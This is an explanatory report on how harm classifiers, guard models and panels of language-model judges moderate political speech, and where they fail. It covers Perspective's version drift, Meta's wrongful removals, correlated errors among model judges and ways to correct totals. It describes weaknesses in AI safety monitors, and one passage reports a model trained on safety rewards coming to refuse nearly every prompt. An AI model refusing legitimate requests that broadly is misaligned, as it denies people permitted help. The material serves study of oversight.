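If two guard models each flag 5% of sentences, a kappa of 0.604 means that when one flags a sentence, the other has about a 62% chance of flagging it too. With a kappa of 0.301, the chance is about 34%.

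MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more closely with a list of sexual words than with Llama Guard. Much of their agreement with each other may therefore come from sexual content. Even their kappa of 0.604 is thus weak evidence that they would agree on political speech. Llama Guard differs partly because its categories come from Meta's usage policy. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy.

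On political content, the guard models' policies differ even more. The test set in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains 1,412 Chinese political prompts, of which the Qwen team considers 862 harmful. A guard model that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of about 76 out of 100. The seven rival guard models scored between 5.7 and 48.3, so they let through most of the prompts that the Qwen team considers harmful. Llama Guard 3's score of 19.8 implies that it caught only about one in nine.

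The largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 depends heavily on how an operator treats the prompts it labels "controversial". The F1 is 88.6 if those prompts count as unsafe, but 72.3 if they count as safe, which is slightly worse than flagging every prompt. The model must therefore have labelled as "controversial" many of the political prompts that the Qwen team considers harmful.

The "controversial" label comes from disagreement between models, not between people. The Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, to make one stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked a text controversial if their labels differed. It then repeated the process with the halves swapped.

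This method finds texts near the models' learned boundary between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily the texts that divide the public. If both models classify a slogan as safe with high confidence, it will not be labelled controversial, even if half the population finds it hateful. An operator who sends only replies labelled controversial to human reviewers would miss it.

The "controversial" label, meant to leave room for different policies, also loses its purpose when Qwen3Guard is used as a reward model. In the experiment where the Qwen team trained a language model on safety verdicts alone, a "safe" verdict earned a reward of 1, while "controversial" and "unsafe" both earned 0, so the model was trained to avoid both.

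Policies also vary more for users' requests than for a model's replies. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets allow borderline requests on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others block them. A request for a speech against immigration could lead to a sober policy argument or to abuse, and a monitor can't determine which from the request alone.

Even a perfect toxicity monitor could miss a language model's one-sided political answers if they were polite. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service look for explicit harm and do not detect ideological bias.

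### One classifier as labeller, filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, and they describe cases where Perspective had also supplied training labels or filtered the data. The table shows why grading a model with the same classifier that filtered its data can be misleading. It uses a hypothetical collection of 10,000 texts and a classifier that catches 90% of crude attacks and 10% of polite ones, but also flags 40% of angry but harmless posts.

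| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crude attacks | 700 | 70 |
| Polite attacks | 300 | 270 |
| Angry but harmless posts | 500 | 300 |
| Other harmless texts | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Texts the classifier flags | 860 | 0 |

The filtered collection still contains 340 attacks, none of which the classifier detects, because the filter has removed everything it flags. The polite share of attacks has risen from 30% to 79%, and the collection has also lost 200 harmless posts. A language model trained on it would not copy these proportions exactly, but it would probably get a good score from the same classifier, and that score would not reflect the polite attacks or the missing anger.

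The problem also affects the development of new classifiers. Suppose researchers label the original 10,000 texts with this classifier and test new classifiers against those labels. A new classifier that made no mistakes would flag all 1,000 attacks, but only 660 of them would be labelled "attack". It would also be marked wrong for not flagging 200 harmless posts that the old classifier had mislabelled as attacks. Its F1 would be 0.71, while an exact copy of the old classifier would score 1.

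Evaluating a model with a different classifier from the one used as its reward helps, provided the second classifier suits the text. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used one hate-speech classifier as the reward and another for evaluation, following a published example that other researchers have also adopted. But the second classifier's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests it was built for Danish, and the prompts were in English. It is independent of the reward, but its scores may be a poor measure of whether the replies were hateful.

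Models used as judges can also be linked through their training data. To avoid grading the trained language model with Qwen3Guard itself, the Qwen team used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B. An earlier version of Qwen3-235B had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so Qwen3-235B was not fully independent. It was still the stricter judge. For the model trained to be both safe and helpful, it rated 13.5% of replies unsafe, about seven times WildGuard's 1.9%.

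General tests of ability can miss changes in what a model refuses to answer. The language model trained on safety verdicts alone came to refuse nearly every prompt in the safety test, but its score on a mathematics test rose slightly, from 19.1% to 19.5%, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. Many of the refusals were appropriate, since the safety test contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A developer would need to test a model on legitimate political questions to find out whether it had also stopped answering those.

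## Moderation systems in use

A platform that deletes every post above a toxicity threshold changes what people discuss as well as how politely they discuss it, because some political subjects attract far more insults than others. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) measured this side effect by removing the tweets with high toxicity scores from a representative set of five million US political tweets and comparing the rest with the full set. Their revised version (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same basic approach.

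### How deletion changes the subject

The comparison relies on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Each tweet is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the collection is a cloud of points. Deleting tweets at random would barely change the cloud's centre and spread, but deleting mostly tweets about abortion would move the centre away from that subject.

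Habibi and colleagues combine the change in centre and the change in spread into one number, the Bhattacharyya distance. For two bell-shaped distributions in a single dimension, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the distance is:

¼ (m₁ − m₂)² ÷ (v₁ + v₂) + ½ ln[(v₁ + v₂) ÷ (2√(v₁v₂))]

The first part grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become less equal. Both parts are zero if deletion changes neither the centre nor the spread.

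The distance has no natural unit, so the researchers compared it with the effect of deleting whole topics. Removing tweets that scored above 0.8 distorted the collection about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics, although no topic vanished entirely in this simulation. The distortion was about 20% of the maximum. The threshold removed only about 3% of the tweets, while four topics of average size would contain 6%.

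Part of the change could come from losing rude wording, since embeddings reflect a tweet's wording as well as its subject. To test this, Habibi and colleagues removed the toxicity-related component from the embeddings and measured again. The distortion remained, and they conclude that it comes from a change in the mix of topics rather than the loss of toxic language. The correction is probably imperfect, because it removes only the rudeness that the toxicity measure captures.

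The distortion can reflect both real differences in toxicity between topics and classifier error. If 5% of tweets about abortion and 1% of tweets about road building are toxic, a perfect classifier would still delete a share of the abortion tweets five times as large. A classifier that also reacts to words like "killed", as Perspective did in the television study, would delete even more of them. The simulation doesn't separate the two causes, and a better classifier could fix only the classifier error.

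As an alternative to deletion, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite toxic tweets in politer language. This lowered the tweets' average toxicity score from 0.71 to 0.26 and caused much less distortion than deletion. But a rewrite can keep a tweet's topic while changing its claim. "The minister lied about the deaths" and "I question the minister's account of the deaths" would probably have similar embeddings, although only the first makes an accusation. A platform that rewrote tweets would also be publishing words its users had not written.

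### A decade of Perspective scores

A simulation can score every tweet with the same model, but the model behind a live service can change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language evolve. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw published no list of changes and gave users no way to stay with an earlier version. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there.

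In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that developers use to test whether a language model will continue them in a toxic way. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number marked as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring with the later version also changed the ranking of 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, although the models' answers were the same.

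Drift of this size could be larger than the political trend being measured. Suppose a researcher finds that 4% of posts are toxic one year, then scores the next year's posts with a version of the classifier that flags 49% fewer posts when given the same texts. Toxicity will appear to halve even if nobody's behaviour has changed. By comparison, Frimer and colleagues reported that incivility among members of Congress rose 23% over a decade. Scoring all the posts at once avoids the problem within a study, but anyone who repeats the study later may get a different result.

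Perspective's scores also varied by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found higher toxicity scores for German text than for comparable text in other languages. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Researchers could not explain these gaps because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, what instructions they followed for each language or which texts they saw.

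Research also undermined the assumption, in Perspective's definition of toxicity, that toxic comments tend to drive people away. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues describe, removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. Another study found that hostility toward the other side was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter. A remark that makes a politician's supporters leave a discussion may attract opponents, so an annotator's guess about whether "people" would leave depends on which people they have in mind.

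After Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to check an old score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Later classifiers can be compared against these scores, but the archive cannot score new posts. Switching to OpenAI's moderation service would not prevent drift, since the model it labels "latest" can change under the same name. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be worse.

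### Meta's account of its own mistakes

Large platforms' own classifiers are harder to study than Perspective, and much of the evidence about them comes from the companies. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acknowledged that its automated systems had removed too much content. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that using them to look for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company was now focusing its own searches on illegal content and severe violations, and relying more on user reports for the rest.

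Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day* notes that Donald Trump and his allies had accused Meta of bias against conservatives before the change. EFF (2025), a digital-rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission and pointed to reports that its mistakes had also included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes the 2025 figure as the lowest since 2018. The fall combines the effects of less scanning, Meta's January 2025 rewrite of its hateful-conduct policy, and any change in what people posted, so it is not a count of earlier mistaken removals.

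Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its classifiers have not improved, so precision is more informative. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong.

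Meta has also described the same errors as a share of everything people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts that share at less than 0.1%, although it also notes that the number of false positives rose by more than 100% in the last quarter of 2025. Such a small share can still be a large number of errors, and Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts the wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

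These global averages provide almost no information about political speech. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam, more than 100 times the number of hateful posts it removed. In an average that covers both, precision would fall by less than one percentage point even if every hateful-conduct removal were wrong.

### Where the wrongful removals came from

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has examined several removals of political content. Harm classifiers were not always at fault.

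In one case, Meta employees added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank of banned images, and a matching program then removed copies across the platform. According to Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. The program matched the image correctly, but each removal repeated the employees' mistake of adding it to the bank.

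In two cases from the war between Israel and Hamas, Meta wrongly removed content because it had lowered a threshold. After the attack of 7 October 2023, it reduced the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content about the conflict. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* quotes the Oversight Board as saying that this caught more harmful posts but also raised the risk of removing legitimate ones. Two months later, Meta had still not restored the old thresholds. Meta had chosen to accept more false alarms, but someone who saw only the removals might have concluded that the classifiers had become biased.

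Errors can also come from the rules and how they are interpreted. In *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), the Oversight Board found that Meta had applied its bullying policy too broadly to a satirical picture of politicians, and warned that such errors could weaken criticism of candidates during an election. Meta (2025) describes a harder case from Kenya, in which a commenter called a politician's Kikuyu supporters "tugeges". Meta translates the word as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people and had removed the comment under its ban on slurs. The comment targeted both an ethnic group and a political following, so a classifier could apply the slur list correctly and still remove a comment that many Kenyans would read as political mockery.

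Meta's systems also miss hostility. In February 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis to abuse Black people, and it recommended that Meta audit and regularly update its training data. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, welcomed the decision. A keyword-based classifier would be prone to miss such posts, since the emoji is usually harmless.

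### Language models take over reviews

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use newer AI systems more widely and rely less on outside moderators, though it still planned to have people handle some nuanced cases (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). Meta aims to automate at least 90% of reviews in some categories by the end of the year.

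Meta told the *Financial Times* that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If Meta's reference labels are sound, that is an overall improvement, but the models could still make more errors than reviewers on political posts. The models' errors may also be more alike, because copies of one model will tend to repeat the same mistake about a new slogan everywhere, while different reviewers will often make different mistakes.

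On 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, its spokesman said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken down the account. Neither explanation involves a classifier judging political text.

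The same is probably true of the Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. It disappeared during a rally and was back by early the next morning. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) describes a notice that cited Meta's rules on "account integrity". Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, never learned even that much about why half of his campaign's Facebook ads stopped running in September. He wrote in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands* (Brown, 2026) that his team was "still not entirely sure why".

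In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta in the electoral court of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its evidence included a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("presidiário"), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouritism. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too.

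Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. But technical errors can easily affect candidates unequally. A translation model might confuse two similar Portuguese words regardless of which candidate the sentence is about, and the mistake would help the candidate whose opponents used the word more. Anyone with access to the translation tool could test this by putting Lula's name in the same sentence and checking whether the error recurs.

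The Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about the No Kings and Brazilian cases on 20 October. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board asked why the accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent accounts an extra human review. The Board also said Meta's fraud-policy action against ad accounts linked to Lula should have gone to specialist reviewers.

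Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test of Meta's ad moderation before the same election. The organisation submitted 15 Portuguese-language ads to Facebook, and Meta failed to stop more than half of those containing election disinformation. Amnesty withdrew the ads before they could run. Fifteen ads are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result suggests that too much moderation was not the only problem in Brazil.

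### From unequal removals to bias

When a platform removes more posts from one political side, people on that side often blame a biased classifier. Other possible explanations are that the side breaks the rules more often, or that the rules cover its typical form of hostility but not the other side's. The table gives invented figures for each explanation. In every case, sides A and B each write 100,000 posts, and the platform removes 2,000 of A's and 1,000 of B's.

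| Explanation | Side | Removed | Removed wrongly | Break the platform's rule | Would break a broader rule |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Different behaviour | A | 2,000 | 200 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| | B | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uneven rule | A | 2,000 | 200 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| | B | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Biased classifier | A | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | B | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

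The classifier catches 80% of rule-breaking posts in every row. If it is biased, checking the removed posts reveals this, because 60% of A's removals are wrong, compared with 20% of B's. The same check cannot show whether the two sides' supporters behave differently or the rule treats them unevenly. To find out, someone must judge the posts again under another rule. For example, if the platform's rule protects religions but not parties, B's supporters may be attacking party members just as viciously as A's supporters attack believers.

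A classifier can also be biased in which violations it misses. If it catches 80% of one side's violations and 40% of the other's, it will remove twice as many posts from the first side, even if both sides break the rules equally often and every removal is correct. Only a check of the posts left up would reveal the problem. User reports may also cause uneven removals, especially now that Meta relies on them more. If one side's opponents report posts more eagerly than the other's do, more of that side's posts will reach a reviewer.

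To tell these causes apart, researchers would need random samples of removed and surviving posts from both sides. People would judge each post under the platform's written rule, without seeing its author or the platform's decision. The judges should come from both sides, since annotators' politics can affect how they rate posts about race and other divisive subjects. Researchers would also need to know which system acted on each post, at what threshold, and whether a user had reported it. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of a lowered threshold or a spam detector for political bias in a text classifier.

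Researchers would need about 1,600 removed posts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful-removal rates of 9% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Misses are harder to find. In the table's first row, 450 of the 98,000 posts that A's supporters still have online break the rule, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only four or five of them.

Successful appeals are a poor substitute for such samples. The 98% success rate for the Colombian cartoon covers only people who thought an appeal was worth the effort, and they all appealed over the same image. If one party's supporters trust the platform less and appeal less often, appeals will also undercount wrongful removals of their posts. News coverage is skewed towards famous accounts and dramatic moments. The autumn complaints from No Kings, Nixon and Lula are good evidence that Meta made mistakes,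 but they don't show how many comparable accounts on the right had similar problems.

Outsiders seldom have the data they need to assess these systems, because removed posts disappear from public view and platforms keep the classifier scores and reasons for removal private. Meta has not given even the Oversight Board all the figures it has requested. The Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* describes a post that accused Jewish people of blackmailing politicians, which Meta left up until the Board intervened. In that case, the Board repeated an earlier request for accuracy audits comparable across languages or regions. Meta had offered to share accuracy data confidentially, but by 2026 the Board was still waiting for it.

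Meta also declined to track how common attacks on particular protected groups are, citing limited resources. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's effects on human rights in Israel and Palestine, had recommended such tracking. Without it, a rise in removals of antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts could be due to an increase in such posts or to a more sensitive classifier.

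Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company is giving more researchers access to the Meta Content Library, including for work on elections. Researchers could use the library to look for harmful posts that Meta's systems missed. To measure wrongful removals, they would also need the library to include removed posts and Meta's reasons for removing them.

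## Remedies, and what they mean for overseeing AI at scale

Unlike outside researchers, platforms and AI developers can see every text their classifiers have judged. They can draw a random sample of these texts, have people label it under the current policy, and compare these labels with the classifier's. Every other remedy depends on this one, because nobody can tell whether a fix has worked without fresh labels on text the classifier handles in actual use.

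### Testing in the setting of use

Test results from other settings are a poor substitute for testing a classifier on the kind of text it will judge. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open classifiers on four collections of hate speech. Llama Guard 3 was the best on text written by language models, with an F1 of 85.3 out of 100, and the worst on comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, at 55.5. Detoxify came first on those comments and last on the other three collections. A developer who chose a classifier by its average score could easily have picked the wrong one for their setting.

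Estimating precision requires people to label only a hundred or two of the flagged posts. Estimating recall requires many more labels because hateful posts are rare. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 hateful posts, and at the average rate in HateDay, 0.7%, a random sample would need about 14,000 posts to contain that many. Sampling high-scoring posts more heavily reduces the number of labels needed, but it makes the estimate unstable because each hateful post found among the low scores must then represent many others.

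The results also go out of date. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers had validated Perspective's recommended thresholds only for particular collections and tasks. A sample from September is weak evidence of how a classifier will judge slogans that appear in November.

If a test shows a weakness, the developer can retrain the classifier on broader data. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write short monologues about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented people. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced selection of these texts raised its average F1 on the four collections from 70.7 to 78.4.

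This is a substantial gain, but none of the 34 groups is political. Also, more than half of the invented people were based on posts from 4chan's politics board that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for identity attacks, so none of those people could have been based on polite or coded hatred that Perspective missed.

### Correcting totals

Researchers often need only an overall figure, such as the share of posts that are hateful, or a comparison between two parties. A small labelled sample can correct such figures even if the classifier is still wrong about many individual posts.

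An accurate classifier can still need the correction. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* describes a test of Perspective on 448,000 news-site comments in November 2022. Perspective classified 92% of them correctly, but its labels showed a small negative link between a comment's likes and its toxicity that did not appear in the human labels. The researchers also reviewed 48 studies that relied on text classifiers and found that only one had corrected for this kind of error.

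Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a correction that works however biased the classifier is. People label a random sample of the texts, and a statistical model learns to predict their labels from the classifier's output and other information. Each text that a person has labelled then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ π

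Here π is the probability of choosing that text for labelling. Unlabelled texts keep their predicted values. If people label 200 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.02, so each error they find counts 50 times, once for the post itself and 49 times for posts that nobody read. If the predicted share of toxic posts is 15%, and the predictions for the labelled posts are six percentage points too high on average, the corrected estimate is 9%.

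In one test, Egami and colleagues used Flan-UL2, an open language model, to estimate how common toxicity was in 500 texts. The model classified only 57% of the texts correctly, and its estimate was off by 34.8 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand labels removed almost all of the bias.

However, most of the accuracy came from the hand labels. The typical error was 5.0 percentage points with the 100 hand labels alone, and adding the model's output reduced it only to 4.9. On a misinformation task, where the model was right 78% of the time, adding its output reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3. The correction prevents a bad classifier from doing harm for this purpose, but a classifier has to be fairly good to save much labelling.

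Comparisons between groups need labelled examples from each group, because the classifier may make different errors on each one. In one simulation in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome under study, and the uncorrected analysis got the direction of an effect wrong. With 100 to 400 hand labels, the researchers' own correction method recovered the true effect on average. Researchers could use a similar correction to check the reported rise in incivility in Congress.

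These methods treat the hand labels as correct, which is doubtful for political speech. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a step to correct those labels. In its main example, two people label each sampled text and an expert reviews some of the results. The expert's decisions are used to correct the ordinary labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. The expert must also review some texts on which the two people agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

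Chew and Williams state that, for subjective tasks, the "truth" in their method is the label the chosen review process would assign. A progressive and a conservative expert could therefore get very different estimates of how many posts violate their standards, even if each estimate is unbiased by that expert's own standard. Moderators also can't use any of these corrections to decide whether to remove a particular post.

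### Asking several models to vote

An operator who needs a verdict on each post can ask several models and take the majority verdict. This works well if the models make mistakes independently. Three models that are each right 71% of the time would then reach the right majority verdict 80% of the time.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about harm. Individually, the models matched the human choice 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote matched it only 68% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.60.

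A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives about 1.4 for the three models. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, well below its best member's 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes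 closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Weaker models can help because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's majority vote on the harm pairs improved from 67.3% to 71.3%. That is still no better than the average score of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when each judges alone, and with only 300 pairs, some of the improvement could be due to chance.

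Shared errors can also make weak evidence look strong. In another test, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of replies and had ten small models vote on which reply was better. The difference between the two sets of replies was statistically significant in 79% of the draws when they counted the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted the 100 pairs. A developer who compares the safety of two language models should therefore base the margin of error on the number of texts, however many judges read each one.

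### Passing hard cases to people

Disagreement between models can still help an operator decide what people should review. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. But if every split decision had gone to a person, people would have had to review 68% of the items, and they would not have seen the roughly 29 items that the models unanimously got wrong.

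A single classifier's confidence score and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label have the same weakness, because either can pass a disputed post as a clear case.

An operator could instead send all political text to human reviewers, regardless of the harm classifier's output. This requires a detector of political text. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) tested three on a balanced mixture of texts. The best, Political DEBATE, classified 90.4% of the texts correctly, compared with 69.5% and 76.3% for the other two. It missed political texts more often than it flagged non-political ones, and misses are the worse error here because the missed texts never reach a reviewer.

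Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar text. Volf and Simko trained four models on 28 datasets, leaving out a different one each time. The average F1 was about 97 on the datasets used in training and 92 on those left out.

An F1 of 92 is good, but real posts would probably be harder to classify. Many of the non-political texts were recipes, film summaries or product reviews. A text counted as political only if politics was its main topic, so a post about football that ended with a coded slogan would count as non-political. All 207,150 Reddit comments in one dataset were labelled non-political by topic, although Rajadesingan and colleagues had found plenty of political discussion in subreddits about other subjects. New slogans are a particular problem because a harm classifier and a political-text detector could both miss them for the same reason.

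Checking whether errors fall more heavily on one political side requires another classifier to identify each text's political leaning, which is a much harder task. Volf and Simko report that the F1 of one of their models fell from 84.9 on familiar datasets to 64.1 on unfamiliar ones. They also cite research in which such classifiers were more than 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but barely 65% accurate on tweets by ordinary users.

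Even a perfect detector would leave people with too much to read. In the HateDay study, reviewing a tenth of one day's English tweets would have taken about 2,000 moderators.

### Predicting what each group would say

Human reviewers also disagree, and a classifier can be trained to predict that disagreement. The simplest method is to train it on soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who chose each answer. Muhumuza and colleagues found that this made the model they tested less overconfident but not significantly more accurate.

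Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each annotator would label a text. The operator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws annotators who fit the description and combines their predicted labels. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not which jury is right. Suppose a model perfectly predicts what share of each of two equally large political groups would object to each of three posts. The table shows what happens to the posts under three reasonable rules.

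| Would object: group A / group B | Remove if most people object | Remove if most of either group objects | Remove if most of both groups object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 70% | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| 85% / 25% | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| 30% / 60% | Keep | Remove | Keep |

The "either group" rule, which removes a post if either group objects to it, protects minorities from being outvoted but lets each side silence the other by taking offence easily. Requiring both groups to object protects speech, but it leaves up abuse that only its targets recognise. Better predictions would not help an operator choose between the two rules.

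Real predictions are also far from perfect, as Dutta and colleagues found when they used a small model to predict the judgments of American political groups. A group-aware classifier needs annotators from every relevant group, but few datasets record annotators' politics.

### Written policies and checklists

Giving a general language model a written policy at run time at least makes the choice of rule visible. Girón and colleagues developed a checklist that divides the judgement further, into ten narrow questions, and a decision tree combines the answers.

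When Girón and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B directly whether posts from HateXplain were hate speech, its ROC AUC was 0.605, not far above chance. With the checklist it was 0.802. Of the eight models they tested, six did better with the checklist on all five datasets. The smallest, with a billion parameters, did slightly worse with it on two of them.

This comparison favours the checklist, because its prompts contained explanations and worked examples and its decision tree had learned from labelled posts in other datasets, while the direct question had none of these. A fairer comparison is with models trained directly on the same labelled posts. When those posts came from Measuring Hate Speech, a large and varied dataset, all eight directly trained models did better than the checklist on other datasets, but when they came from HateXplain, the checklist did better with five of the eight. The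 checklist seems most useful to a developer who has only a narrow set of labels.

The checklist is also slow. Gemma 3 27B took 2.7 seconds per text on a single graphics processor, while Perspective responds in about a tenth of a second.

Its main advantage for political speech is that people can see where they disagree. Two reviewers may disagree about what the post means, for example about whether the speaker endorses the words, or they may give the same ten answers and disagree only about whether the policy calls for removing the post.

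### Which errors better models can reduce

A post might say, "The senator called Greens vermin. Shameful." A classifier that attributes the insult to the post's author has made a factual error about the text. If the policy allows people to quote abuse in order to condemn it, a classifier that recognises the quotation but still flags the post has misapplied the policy. Whether the senator's own remark should be removed depends on whether political parties deserve the same protection as religions, and people who understand both the remark and the current policy can still disagree about that.

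More capable models should make fewer factual errors, and results from Girón and colleagues give some evidence of this. On HateCheck, whose test sentences have clear answers, the ROC AUC for direct questions rose from 0.812 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.868 for the much larger Gemma 3 27B. On HateXplain, whose annotators often disagreed, the score fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.605. The researchers ran the larger model in a compressed form, which may have reduced its accuracy on both datasets.

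The gap is wider in the 2026 tests by Hossain and colleagues. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark that includes mathematics and factual accuracy, and 65% of the time on the harm preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% and 71% on the same two tests. The more capable models thus scored 26 percentage points higher on the general benchmark but only six points higher on judgements about harm.

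Careless human labels could explain part of this difference, since they would lower every model's score. Another likely reason is that the models and the annotators applied different standards of harm. In that case, some of the "errors" that the three leading models share come from a common standard that differs from the annotators', and a majority vote would only make that standard look better supported.

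Errors in applying a stated policy should also become rarer, but the evidence is mixed. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label hate speech that other language models had written. Its F1 was 0.865, almost the same as the 0.864 of TweetHate, an older specialised classifier. GPT-5-mini's F1 varied widely by group, from 0.959 for texts about Christians to 0.754 for texts about Asian people. It is a small model, so larger ones may do better. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other models in Yue's 2026 audit treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, so newer models still rely on shortcuts.

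However capable models become, someone with authority must still settle disputes over the policy itself, such as whether it should protect political parties. A better model could help by explaining the arguments on each side, finding contradictions in a draft or predicting who will object to it.

### Overseeing AI output that people cannot read

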